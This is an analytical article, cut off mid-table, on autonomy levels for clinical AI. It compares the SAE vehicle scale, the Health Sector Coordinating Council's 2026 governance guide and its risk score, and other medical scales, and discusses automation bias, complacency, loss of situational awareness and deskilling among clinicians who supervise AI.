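# Autonomy levels for clinical AI, and the evidence on automation bias and skill loss

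## Autonomy levels and the four ways human supervision can fail

An autonomy level grades how much of a task an AI system does by itself and how much it leaves to a human. Medicine borrowed the idea from road vehicles, where engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. In *Defining autonomy in medical AI* (2020), Bitterman and colleagues proposed a graded model for medical AI. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of private health organisations that advises the US government, included a five-level scale for American healthcare organisations in its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). At most levels of any such scale, a human still has some job, such as checking each output or stepping in when the system fails. People can fail at that job in four ways: automation bias, complacency, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation.

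A patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a radiographer takes a chest X-ray. Somebody has to decide whether it shows a collapsed lung, pneumonia, a suspicious nodule or nothing of note. If the AI software only advises, it marks a region of the image and gives a probability of disease. A radiologist looks at the image and the mark, and nothing enters the patient's record until she signs the report. She is "in the loop", which means that a human approves each output.

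At the next level, the software acts under supervision. It files a report for every image it classes as normal and moves suspected collapsed lungs to the top of the queue. The radiologist is "on the loop" because she sees a running list of these actions and can reverse any of them. At the final level, the software reports alone and passes only the images it cannot classify to the radiologist, who is then "out of the loop".

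Suppose the software misses a small collapsed lung. The image, and possibly the software, would be the same at each level of autonomy. If the software only advises the radiologist, she still has the image in front of her and a duty to read it. If she supervises the software, she will catch the mistake only if she opens that image from the list marked normal. If the software reports alone, probably nobody will look again until the patient gets worse.

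Most early clinical AI gave advice. In *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), the National Engineering Policy Centre, a British engineering policy body, describes diagnostic tools as decision support, with a clinician confirming the information and making the final decision. The centre therefore called these tools automated rather than autonomous. Its account is a few years old and should be treated as historical.

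### The vehicle scale

The medical versions are based on the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016. SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued the document in January 2014. It took most of the levels from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and added one for full automation.

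Everything in the scale rests on a definition of the driving task. The task covers what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what turns up, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It leaves out the choice of where to go and when. SAE International then asks five things about an automated feature:

- Does it either steer or control speed?
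- Does it do both at once?
- Does it also watch the road and respond to objects and events?
- Does it also perform the fallback, the response when something breaks or when the car leaves the conditions for which the maker designed the feature?
- Do any such conditions limit it at all?

The answers fix the level.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
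|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A human who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
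| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2, a car might hold its lane and its distance on a motorway while the driver watches throughout and corrects it. At Level 3, a traffic-jam feature does the whole driving task, and the human may stop watching but must take over when the system requests it. SAE International distinguishes monitoring the system from being receptive to its requests, in the way that a person can notice a fire alarm without having kept watch on it. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and then the human must drive. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over, so if the person in the driver's seat is asleep when the motorway ends, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

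SAE International calls the limiting conditions the operational design domain. They can include road type, weather, time of day, speed and place, and a level means little without them. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A higher level therefore does not mean a better or smarter machine. SAE treats the numbers as unranked labels and does not allow fractions such as 2.5.

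The levels also impose no requirements. SAE International describes them as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative" and as technical rather than legal, and it warns against concluding from a level that a feature is unsafe or non-compliant. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the feature to do, and no complete set of tests exists to confirm the assignment.

Under the scale, a person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as the human who is ready to take over. The level records the role that the design gives the human and is not evidence that humans can perform it. SAE International acknowledges this difficulty in a note on systems that monitor the user. It regards them as a countermeasure to misuse, including over-reliance through complacency, and considers them most useful at Levels 2 and 3, where the machine does most of the work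 and a human is still the safeguard.

SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous", reasoning that even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and obey their users. Medical authors still use the word, but "autonomy level" refers only to how work is divided between system and human.

### What carries over to medicine

The questions about roles carry over well to medicine, since one can ask of any clinical system who does the task, who watches, and who takes over when it fails. The limiting conditions have a medical counterpart too. If a developer validated a chest X-ray system only on adults who stood at a fixed machine, its level does not hold for images of children or images from a portable bedside machine. It also helps to grade features rather than whole products. A car can offer Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 parking, and a radiology package can give advice on nodules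 and file normal reports without approval.

SAE International's vehicle scale excludes systems that only inform, alert or warn, because the driver still performs the entire task. Software that marks a nodule for a radiologist resembles a blind-spot warning, so a strict reading of the scale would leave much clinical decision support unclassified. A medical scale needs to include such software because wrong advice can change a diagnosis. Driving also has no real equivalent of the clinician who signs every output. A Level 2 driver is on the loop, because she corrects the car after it acts rather than approving each turn of the wheel beforehand.

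Supervision is also less divided in driving than in medicine. A car has one driver at a time and one continuous task, while a patient with a chest X-ray has a referring doctor, a radiographer, a radiologist and a ward team, who work at different hours and may never speak. In some settings two radiologists review the same image, and the National Engineering Policy Centre asks whether an algorithm could replace one of them. The remaining radiologist would then be both an independent reader and the only human check on the software. The vehicle scale cannot describe this arrangement, and the doctor who receives the report may not know which arrangement produced it.

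Mistakes also come to light at very different speeds in driving and in medicine. A driver can notice within seconds that the car has drifted out of its lane. A nodule that a reader misses may become a cancer diagnosis years later in another hospital, and the reader may never hear of it. Some clinical work, such as anaesthesia, mechanical ventilation and continuous drug infusion, is closer to driving. Even so, a car in trouble can stop at the roadside, while a patient with a collapsed lung cannot wait, so sending the image back to the human queue is a safe fallback only if somebody reads it in time.

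Often there is no agreed correct answer by which to judge either the software or its supervisor. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses the case of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow. The World Health Organization's criteria require that abnormal plasma cells of a single lineage make up at least 10% of the cells in the marrow. But plasma cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists disagree about the borderline ones enough to change the diagnosis in a fair number of cases. When developers settle these disagreements by majority vote, the training labels no longer show which cells were borderline. An accuracy of 94% on a test set then measures agreement with a standard set by vote. When a clinician overrules the software, it may be impossible to tell which of them was wrong.

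The handover from machine to human is a further problem, perhaps the most serious one for systems that work with little supervision. A Level 3 car has to detect that it is about to leave its operational design domain and alert the driver in time to take over. The nearest clinical equivalent is a model that abstains from classifying a case when its confidence is low. In Gitau's example, a model assigns a cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a different, immature cell, but in practice the user often sees only the more probable label. For abstention to work, the model's confidence must match its accuracy, so that it is right in about 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70%. According to research Gitau cites, modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. An overconfident model keeps some cases it should pass on, and a radiologist who sees only the cases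 it passes on will never see them.

### The four hazards

A level assigns the human a role. The four hazards are ways in which a competent, well-meaning person comes to perform that role badly.

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output without checking it. It can lead to commission errors, in which the clinician acts on wrong advice. For example, the software marks a blood vessel as a nodule, the radiologist agrees, and the patient has an unnecessary scan. It can also lead to omission errors, in which the clinician fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, the software marks nothing, and the radiologist misses a small collapsed lung that she would have seen if she had read the image without the software. Gitau considers the bias most dangerous when staff are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, and argues that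 all three conditions hold in haematology. This is a plausible inference from the nature of the work, but no measurements support it.

Complacency is reduced vigilance that comes from trust in automation. For example, a radiologist who supervises the list of normal reports and finds no mistakes for three months may begin to open fewer images and spend only a few seconds on each. On most days this does no harm. Complacency is a state of attention, so it can be present even while the software is right every time. Automation bias shows in the decision on a particular case, and it can affect a radiologist who studied the image closely but then deferred to the software's mark. The two overlap, since a supervisor who has stopped looking will make more omission errors. It is also hard to say where complacency starts, because nobody can check everything and some relaxation is sensible if the system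 is reliable. How much is sensible depends on the system's error rate and the harm that one missed case would do.

Situational awareness is a clinician's understanding of the current state of the patient and the device, and of what will happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three stages: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting how the situation will develop. For example, suppose an infusion pump in intensive care automatically adjusts a drug to keep a patient's blood pressure steady, and the patient is bleeding internally. The pump raises the dose overnight, so the pressure on the monitor looks fine until the pump reaches its maximum dose and sounds an alarm. The doctor then has to notice that the dose has tripled (perception), realise that the drug was hiding a loss of blood (comprehension) and foresee that the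 pressure will collapse unless the patient receives blood and someone stops the bleeding (projection).

The doctor could have watched the blood pressure for hours, without any complacency, and still missed the bleeding because the pump removed the sign that would have revealed it. A doctor adjusting the dose by hand would have known by midnight. The National Engineering Policy Centre makes a similar point about automated pain relief in intensive care, where designers need to understand the wider implications of letting a machine choose the dose. A Level 3 driver faces the same problem as the doctor responding to the alarm, because taking over requires an understanding of the situation that neither was required to maintain.

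Skill degradation, or deskilling, is the decay of a skill through disuse. In Gitau's example, pathologists hand the routine part of bone marrow analysis to software, so they see the full range of cell appearances less often. They may then lose some of the perceptual fluency they need to recognise when the software is wrong. This is also a prediction, which could be tested by measuring clinicians' unaided performance (with the AI switched off) before and after a period of use.

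Such a comparison would not detect never-skilling, in which a trainee fails to acquire a skill because AI did the task during training. A trainee who has only reviewed cells that software had already classified has no earlier skill level to decline from, so researchers would have to compare her with trainees who learned without the software. The remedy also differs, because an expert who is out of practice can perhaps recover the skill with some refresher work, whereas the trainee has to learn it for the first time.

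Automation bias, complacency and loss of situational awareness arise while a person is using the system, within a single case or over a run of shifts. Skill degradation builds up over months or years and remains when the system is off. It also makes the other three hazards worse, since a radiologist who reads less well is less able to tell a correct mark from a wrong one. Its effect is more direct during an outage. If a hospital names its radiologists as the fallback for software that reports normal X-rays, it depends on their unaided performance at a task they have practised less because of the software.

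## How a hospital uses the levels: the Health Sector Coordinating Council guide of 2026

Before clinicians start using an AI product, a hospital has to decide how hard to question the vendor, what to write into the contract and whether its board needs to know. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's 2026 guide offers a way to use the product's autonomy level in each decision.

A task group in the council's Cybersecurity Working Group wrote the guide. It is dated May 2026, and the council released it on 1 June, according to its press release, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). The working group has almost 500 members, including hospitals, insurers, drug companies and makers of medical devices. Ed Gaudet of Censinet, which sells risk-management software to healthcare organisations, led the task group with Bill Reid of Google and Samantha Jacques of the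 hospital group McLaren Health. Contributors included staff of the device makers Philips and BD, whose products hospitals would assess with the guide.

The guide is voluntary. The council uses "must" for baseline requirements, "should" for strong recommendations and "may" for options, but even a "must" binds a hospital only once the hospital makes it an internal rule. The guide is about cybersecurity, which here means attacks on AI systems, data privacy and integrity, the supply chain, and keeping services running when a system fails. It covers clinical safety only where that overlaps with these topics, and the council tells hospitals to run a broader AI governance programme alongside it. This narrow scope explains many of the risk score's omissions.

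The guide names no hospital that uses the scale and reports no results from trying the scale or the score on real purchases. It is therefore evidence of what an industry body recommends, not of what hospitals do.

### The five levels

The levels themselves take up about half a page in an appendix.

| Level | What the AI does | Human role | Example in the guide | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
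| 1, assisted intelligence | Supports human decisions | Keeps full control | Spell check, clinical alerts | None (the guide lists low adoption risk as a benefit) |
| 2, augmented intelligence | Carries out complex tasks | In the loop, approves actions | Radiology software that flags anomalies | Disrupted workflow if recommendations are unclear |
| 3, partial autonomy | Carries out decisions in bounded contexts | On the loop, supervises and intervenes | Triage bots | Escalation protocols must be flawless |
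| 4, conditional or high autonomy | Acts independently and escalates exceptional cases | Out of the loop for standard operations | Automated supply chain | Reduced transparency |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without human oversight | None | None; theoretical in clinical care | Ethical and safety risks |

The chest X-ray software from the previous section would be at Level 2 when it only advises, Level 3 when it acts under supervision and Level 4 when it reports alone.

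None of the risks the guide states is one of the four hazards. At Level 2, the council worries about unclear recommendations that disrupt the workflow. A clear, confident recommendation that is wrong would not disrupt the workflow, and a busy radiologist is most likely to accept that kind. At Level 3, the council wants the software to escalate cases flawlessly, but a supervisor is there mainly for the cases it fails to escalate.

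The only example at Level 4 is a supply chain, where a typical failure is a late delivery. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), a companion document from April on buying AI from vendors, lists clinical products that act on their own. They include insulin pumps that adjust the dose automatically, ventilators that adapt their support to the patient, and IDx-DR, a screening system for diabetic eye disease that the council labels "autonomous diagnosis". A hospital placing such a product on the scale has no clinical example at Level 4 to compare it with.

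The guide's Level 4 also combines Levels 3 and 4 of SAE International's vehicle scale, which differ in whether a human has to be ready to take over. In a hospital, that difference may decide whether a radiologist has to be on duty overnight, so two products at the guide's Level 4 can need different staffing.

### From the intake form to the boardroom

Before a hospital buys or builds an AI system, the Health Sector Coordinating Council wants the manager or department asking for it, called the sponsor, to fill in a form. The form covers the system's intended use and users, likely clinical or operational impact, autonomy level, types of data, connections to other systems, known failure modes and a plan for monitoring. The companion guide extends this to pilots and to AI features inside products the hospital already owns. This is useful because a firmware update can add AI to a scanner without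 a purchase that would trigger a review.

The form also contains a risk score, which places the system in a Low, Medium, High or Critical tier. In the council's chart of responsibilities, the security team and the system's owner assign the tier, the chief information security officer is accountable for it, and clinical leaders and the patient safety officer advise. This arrangement makes sense for a cybersecurity guide, but the people who know most about how radiologists behave when they use software do not make the final decision on the tier.

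The tier determines how many questions the vendor has to answer. Vendors of any AI product that touches identifiable patient data answer 15 essential questions. These cover intended use and known limitations, where the vendor stores the data, how it tested for bias, and whether the hospital can safely switch off or bypass the system. For products in the Medium tier or above, there are six more, including requests for downtime procedures and for validation studies relevant to the clinical setting. Large hospital systems that buy a Critical product use the full 69-question questionnaire in the companion guide. Neither the essential list nor the list of six includes a question about how often users notice when the software is wrong.

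The council sorts most of its sample contract clauses by the size of the hospital, although the form tells hospitals to choose clauses by tier. Small hospitals should give priority to a ban on training models with their patients' data without written permission, and to a right to postpone or reverse updates. Medium-sized hospitals add commitments on performance and availability. Only the supply-chain clauses depend on the tier. For High and Critical products, the vendor has to list the underlying models, data sources and outside services, and give notice within 30 days of material changes. So an autonomy level affects the contract mainly when it moves a product into the High tier. The sample performance clause in the companion guide commits the vendor to a minimum accuracy for the model and a minimum uptime, but not to any level of accuracy for a radiologist working with the model.

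The council also recommends that hospitals have specialists test High and Critical systems by attacking them before launch and at least once a year afterwards, or obtain evidence of such tests from the vendor. It says a small hospital may leave AI to its existing committees until it passes a threshold it chooses, such as five active AI systems or one High or Critical system.

The autonomy level has its most direct effect at board level, where no other rating can reduce its effect. The council wants each board to adopt a statement of risk appetite and review it every year. The statement should set the highest autonomy level that the hospital will permit for clinical decisions without the board's specific awareness. It should also cover AI that directly influences treatment, AI in life-critical systems, and the number of AI-related safety events the board will accept. The council doesn't recommend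 a level. If a board chose Level 2, managers could introduce the X-ray flagging tool without telling the board, but they would have to tell the board before letting the tool file normal reports at Level 3.

The template for the board's quarterly report has one row for the number of systems in each risk tier and another for the number at each autonomy level. A board that reads "two Critical systems" and "three Level 4 systems" cannot tell whether any system is both, because all three Level 4 systems might only order supplies. The row for patient safety events has the qualifier "cyber nexus", meaning a connection to cybersecurity. If a radiologist accepts an AI system's wrong mark on a scan and a patient is harmed, a preparer who follows the template literally would leave the case out because it involves no security breach. Elsewhere in the guide, the council asks for a summary of all AI-related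 incidents and near misses, which would include it.

### Systems that take actions

Autonomy levels grade who makes a decision, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council treats what a system can do as a separate dimension for agentic AI. By this it means systems that plan, use other software and carry out several steps with little human involvement. Such a system might search patient records, place orders or send messages. The council warns that a Level 2 system with these abilities can be more dangerous than a Level 3 system without them. A clinician can ignore a bad recommendation, but an agent may have changed several records before anybody notices.

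In the guide's section "Relationship to Autonomy Levels", the council therefore asks hospitals to assess agentic systems on both dimensions. Its example is an agent that handles prior authorisation, the approval an American insurer requires before paying for certain treatments. The agent reads the patient's record, finds the insurer's criteria, collects the documents and submits the request. The council puts this agent at Level 3 or higher even if staff review every request afterwards, because by then it has already acted.

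This rule clarifies the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. Suppose the X-ray software files normal reports overnight and a radiologist checks all of them at eight in the morning. Although she sees every image, as she would at Level 2, a doctor on the ward may already have sent a patient home at midnight based on an unchecked report. By the council's reasoning, the software belongs at Level 3, because the level depends on whether the human acts before or after the consequences begin.

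For each agentic system, the hospital's inventory should also record how a human can intervene, how long that takes, and whether the intervention stops actions already under way. These entries address the problem of handover more directly than anything in the definitions of the levels. A supervisor who needs ten minutes to stop a drug order has a very different job from one who needs five seconds, though both count as "on the loop".

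The council then says that a human should, at a minimum, approve changes to the medical record, clinical orders, changes to treatment plans, messages to patients and anything difficult to reverse. A human can approve categories of these actions for a system in the High tier, but must approve each action for one in the Critical tier. A hospital that rates a clinical agent Critical partly because it acts alone would then need a human to approve every consequential step, as at Level 2. This seems to rule out Levels 3 and 4 for the riskiest clinical agents, though the council never says so.

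### Working the risk score

The score has five items. A reviewer rates each from 0 to 3 and adds them up.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety impact | None | Indirect | Moderate | High and direct |
| Influence over clinical decisions | None | Informational | Shapes the decision | Drives the decision |
| Autonomy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 or 5 |
| Data sensitivity | None | Limited | Identifiable patient or personal data | Such data at scale, or highly sensitive data |
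| Equity and bias risk | Minimal | Possible | Likely | High impact on a population |

A total of 0 to 4 is Low, 5 to 8 Medium, 9 to 12 High and 13 to 15 Critical. The Health Sector Coordinating Council describes these cut-offs as suggestions and gives no worked examples, so the ratings in the next table are illustrative. Another reviewer could reasonably choose different ones.

| System | Safety | Influence | Autonomy | Data | Equity | Total | Tier |
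|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray flagging tool at Level 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | High |
| Same tool at Level 4, other ratings unchanged | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | High |
| Same tool at Level 4, now driving the decision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 | Critical |
| Supply-ordering system at Level 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Low |

Taking the radiologist out of the loop adds two points to the flagging tool's score but leaves it in the High tier. The tool's other four ratings add up to 9, so it would score 9 at Level 1 and 12 at Level 5. If those ratings didn't change, the tool would stay in the High tier at every autonomy level, and the list of vendor questions would stay the same.

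If nobody reads the image after the software has reported on it, the software no longer just shapes the decision, so a careful reviewer would raise the influence rating from 2 to 3. That brings the total to 13, which is Critical, but only by one point. A reviewer who considered bias possible rather than likely would give 1 for equity instead of 2, which would return the total to 12 and the tool to High.

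The supply-ordering system gets three of its four points from autonomy and is still rated Low. This sensible result shows why a hospital should not read an autonomy level as a measure of danger.

Adding up the ratings has some less sensible effects. A tool with the top rating for safety, influence and autonomy has 9 points and needs four more from data and equity to become Critical. If it used ordinary identifiable patient data (2) and bias was merely possible (1), it would score 12. So software that could directly harm patients, drove the decision and had no human reviewer would be in the same tier as the flagging tool that a radiologist supervises. A Level 1 system can never score more than 12, so a clinical alert can't be rated Critical even if a patient could die when it fails to sound.

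Levels 4 and 5 both score 3, so the total does not distinguish software that hands exceptional cases to a human from software that never does. This matters little for clinical systems while Level 5 remains theoretical. The autonomy score also leaves out whether the software can take actions, which matters more in practice. An agentic assistant at Level 2 gets one point for autonomy, the same as the flagging tool, even though the council considers the ability to act a separate danger. A reviewer would have to account for that danger in the safety rating.

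### Other tiers for the same tool

The guide's template for a hospital AI policy contains a second classification. It also has four tiers, but a reviewer assigns each system a tier from a description instead of a score, and autonomy is not among the criteria. Tier 1, Critical, covers direct clinical decision-making, life safety, FDA-regulated products and large-scale patient data. Tier 2, High, covers systems that influence clinical workflows, hold significant patient data or have become necessary to operations. Tier 3 covers administrative automation, and Tier 4 covers general productivity software.

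The flagging tool influences a clinical workflow, which suggests Tier 2. But the FDA regulates most software that analyses medical images, which suggests Tier 1. The Health Sector Coordinating Council does not explain whether meeting one criterion is enough for Tier 1. If it is, a tool that scores 10 and counts as High on the intake form is Critical under the policy. Tier 1 requires continuous monitoring and the governance committee's approval, while Tier 2 requires periodic monitoring and the committee's review.

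The companion guide uses the same five-item score and cut-offs as the May form but adds two rules. If the score and the written definitions of the tiers disagree, the higher tier applies. A system is also Critical, whatever its score, if it takes clinical actions without human approval, makes direct decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or could cause severe harm or death if it failed. The X-ray tool that reports alone scores 12 points, and these rules make it Critical. The council tells hospitals to use the guides together, but a hospital that used only the May form would rate the same tool High.

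These rules correct the score's weakest results but create new problems. The companion guide's written definitions make decision support Medium if a clinician makes the final decision, as with the flagging tool at Level 2. But the tool scores 10, which is High, and a literal reader would rate it Critical because its failure could cause death if a collapsed lung is missed. Under the rule that the higher tier applies, the tool is Critical. On that reading, much ordinary clinical software would be Critical too, and the tiers would no longer help a hospital decide where to look first.

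The Health Sector Coordinating Council also defines Medium systems as ones where humans review all outputs and errors "are caught through validation processes". This assumes that clinicians catch the errors, which research on automation bias tries to test. Giving a Level 2 system fewer points than a Level 4 system rests on a similar assumption, because human approval justifies the lower score only to the extent that the human notices mistakes.

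### Over-reliance, fallback and skill loss

No item in the score measures whether clinicians over-rely on the software, who takes over when it fails, or how well they would do the task without it. Two radiology departments could buy the same tool and get the same total, although one has experienced radiologists who read each image before they look at the tool's mark, and the other has trainees who have never worked without the tool. The Council does ask for relevant information elsewhere in the guide. It wants every AI system to undergo a hazard analysis and a human-factors review, which examines how people will use the system and where they are likely to go wrong. It also lists automation bias among the ethical concerns that a review should consider, but does not explain how a review should do this.

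The council's most concrete request is that hospitals monitor override rates, meaning how often clinicians reject the software's output. The rate is hard to interpret alone. Suppose the software reads 1,000 X-rays and is wrong about 50 of them. A radiologist who overrides it 50 times, a rate of 5%, may have caught every error, or she may have missed 25 errors and rejected 25 correct outputs. The council also asks hospitals to track the clinical outcomes of overrides, which would help distinguish these cases, at least when the outcome becomes known within a reasonable time.

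In its template for responding to incidents, the council lists a sudden rise in overrides as a sign that a model is failing. It gives no corresponding advice about a fall. A falling rate could mean that the vendor has improved the model or that radiologists have stopped checking its output, and a hospital would need to investigate to find out which. At Level 4 the measure is mostly unavailable, because nobody reviews the standard cases.

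Hospitals that follow the guide will at least have useful records. The council requires systems to log both the AI's recommendation and the clinician's decision, and it wants hospitals to keep these logs with the medical record when the output informed a decision. An analyst could use them to find cases where a radiologist accepted a wrong mark from the AI. The logs would not show what she would have concluded without the mark, unless the hospital also had her record a reading before she saw the software's result.

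The Health Sector Coordinating Council's companion guide mentions over-reliance directly in a list of tests to run before launch. Under this test, hospitals should check that the workflow enforces human verification for critical clinical decisions. The check is useful, but it only tests the workflow. Software that blocks a report until a radiologist clicks "approve" would pass, even if she approves every report within two seconds. To test for over-reliance itself, the hospital would have to insert some wrong outputs and count how many she accepts.

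The requirements for fallback are stricter. Every AI system in a critical workflow must have a written procedure for doing the work without it. Staff who may have to carry it out must be trained and demonstrate competence, and the hospital should keep enough people and equipment to work manually until the system returns. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants downtime drills before launch and a test of the procedure at least once a year. The annual test can be either a live drill or a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined outage. A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it doesn't test whether the radiologists now miss more nodules than they used to or read too slowly to keep up with the emergency department.

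Under the council's guide, a hospital assesses its dependence on each system before launch and again every year. The assessment covers the effects of an outage lasting an hour, a day, three days or a week, how quickly the hospital could substitute something else, and whether staff have lost the skill or capacity to do the work manually. The council calls this last kind of dependence "particularly insidious" because it makes the manual fallback worse over time.

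The guide offers no method for answering the question. A head of department could give an opinion, but a gradual decline is easy to miss from within the department. The hospital would get a better answer by comparing the radiologists' unaided performance on a fixed set of images with their results from before launch. The council does not ask for such a baseline, but a hospital might obtain one with little extra work, because the council already recommends testing new software against the judgement of human experts. The question does not cover never-skilling. The requirement to demonstrate competence would cover it if the hospital names trainees in the fallback procedure and tests them with the software off.

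The guide gives situational awareness the least attention. The council defines it in a note on how the FDA evaluates automated devices, but neither the score nor the fallback requirements include a check on whether a clinician who takes over from a system understands what it has been doing.

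## Other medical autonomy scales compared

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's scale is one of many. A hospital that buys an AI product may find one level in the vendor's brochure, another in a journal article and a third in the code it uses to bill for the service. The scales measure different things, so a level on one cannot be converted to a level on another.

### What each scale grades

Bitterman and colleagues followed the vehicle scale most closely. They kept the usual division of medical AI into assistive and autonomous systems and added grades within it. The grade depends on who watches for and responds to medical events, who is available as a backup, and how limited the system is in medical field, health system and patient population. A Level 5 system could work alone in any medical setting. They thought such a system unlikely in the near term, because developers would have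 to repeat the clinical evaluation for every new field and population.

Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, grade autonomy by who makes the final decision, using drug dosing as an example. Level 0 is standard care without AI. At Level 1, the software recommends a dose, which clinicians are free to ignore. At Level 2, the software changes the dose while doctors check continually. At Level 3, it changes the dose without supervision and calls a human when it is uncertain. At Level 4, it has no human backup. Responsibility passes from the human to the AI at Level 3, but the paper does not explain how software could bear it.

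Festor and colleagues consider the demands on a Level 1 system quite low. They compare such a system to satellite navigation, where a driver who gets a bad direction can still follow the road signs. The comparison holds only if the driver still reads the signs, and automation bias makes that less likely.

In February 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American non-profit that evaluates digital health products, published a four-level scale for prescribing, using high blood pressure as its example. At Level 1, a device displays the patient's readings and a clinician decides what to do. At Level 2, software recommends a new dose and the clinician approves it. At Level 3, software tells the patient to change the dose, and clinicians intervene only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. At Level 4, which PHTI calls hypothetical, software starts and adjusts prescriptions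 with no clinician overseeing it.

In *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, Lyell, Coiera and colleagues (2021) classified 49 machine-learning devices with FDA approval by February 2020 according to what the clinician still contributes. Most of the devices were for diagnosis or triage. With an assistive device, the clinician and the device work on the same question, and the clinician makes the final decision. An "autonomous information" device supplies a measurement, such as how much blood the heart pumps with each beat, which the clinician uses without measuring again. An "autonomous decision" device makes the decision itself, such as which scan a radiologist should read first.

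The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that American clinicians use to bill for their services. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into three categories for payment, based on its output. Assistive software provides relevant data without a score, classification or conclusion. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, but does not interpret it. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion with no physician involved at the time.

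The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a physician accepts or rejects it. At Level II, a physician has a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts treatment and continues until a physician intervenes. "Autonomous" therefore describes how the software gets from input to output, and a physician may still have to approve everything that follows.

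The boundaries between these categories have moved. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) gave "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of a conclusion that autonomous software might reach. Under a May 2026 revision, assistive software may use the phrase "likelihood of". The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, which announced the revision, says that applicants and reviewers wanted clearer boundaries, above all between the assistive and augmentative categories.

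Two scales from 2026 also cover software that carries out several steps. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) grades how much a clinician delegates, from 0 to 5. Software that marks decay on an X-ray is at Level 1, and software that proposes a treatment plan is at Level 2. Systems first act at Level 3, where, for example, a robot guides the drilling for an implant along a path the dentist has approved. A Level 4 system runs a whole workflow with checkpoints, and a Level 5 system works without real-time supervision in a tightly restricted setting. Shujaat names automation bias as a risk at Level 2 and complacency as the principal risk at Level 3. The scale is one author's proposal, and he states that nobody has validated it.

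*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy for medical agents. An assisted agent answers requests, and a clinician confirms every decision. A cooperative agent breaks a task into steps and uses other software, and a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent would do everything from checking the quality of a scan to booking the follow-up appointment, and would pass only exceptions to a human. Zhu and colleagues say no current system fully reaches this level.

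### Surgical robots

Surgery has the most direct count of products by level. In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for medical robots, which Shujaat summarises as running from 0, for a robot that a surgeon controls remotely, to 5, for one that operates alone. Lee, Baker and colleagues used a similar scale, starting at 1, in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024). They screened almost 38,000 records and found 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older robots that gained new clearances in that period.

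| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical testing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Higher autonomy | 0 | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles for transplants. The da Vinci system, used for major abdominal operations, belongs at Level 1 because it copies the surgeon's hand movements. A hair-transplant robot therefore has a higher level than a robot used in cancer surgery. Lee and colleagues accept that levels do not fully classify risk, because risk also depends on the procedure.

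The same kind of robot can also have different levels on different scales. Robots that a surgeon controls remotely, the most common type, are at Level 0 in the 2017 scheme but Level 1 according to Lee and colleagues. A 2026 review, *Surgery 4.0*, places bone-milling robots at Level 4 rather than 3, although both papers describe much the same procedure, in which the robot cuts according to a plan while the surgeon watches. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which Lee and colleagues say it chose to make clear that none of the robots it has cleared is autonomous.

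### One retinopathy screener on every scale

IDx-DR, from the council's list of products that act on their own, is a good case for comparing the scales. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Staff at a general practice photograph the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. The FDA cleared it for adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with retinopathy. The practice refers patients with a positive result to an ophthalmologist, but no doctor has to look at the photographs if the result is negative.

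The AMA itself lists retinal imaging of this kind as autonomous. The other placements below are based on the published definitions, and another reader could justify different ones.

| Scale | Place of the screener | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bitterman and colleagues, up to 5 | High, but below 5 | It works for one disease in one population |
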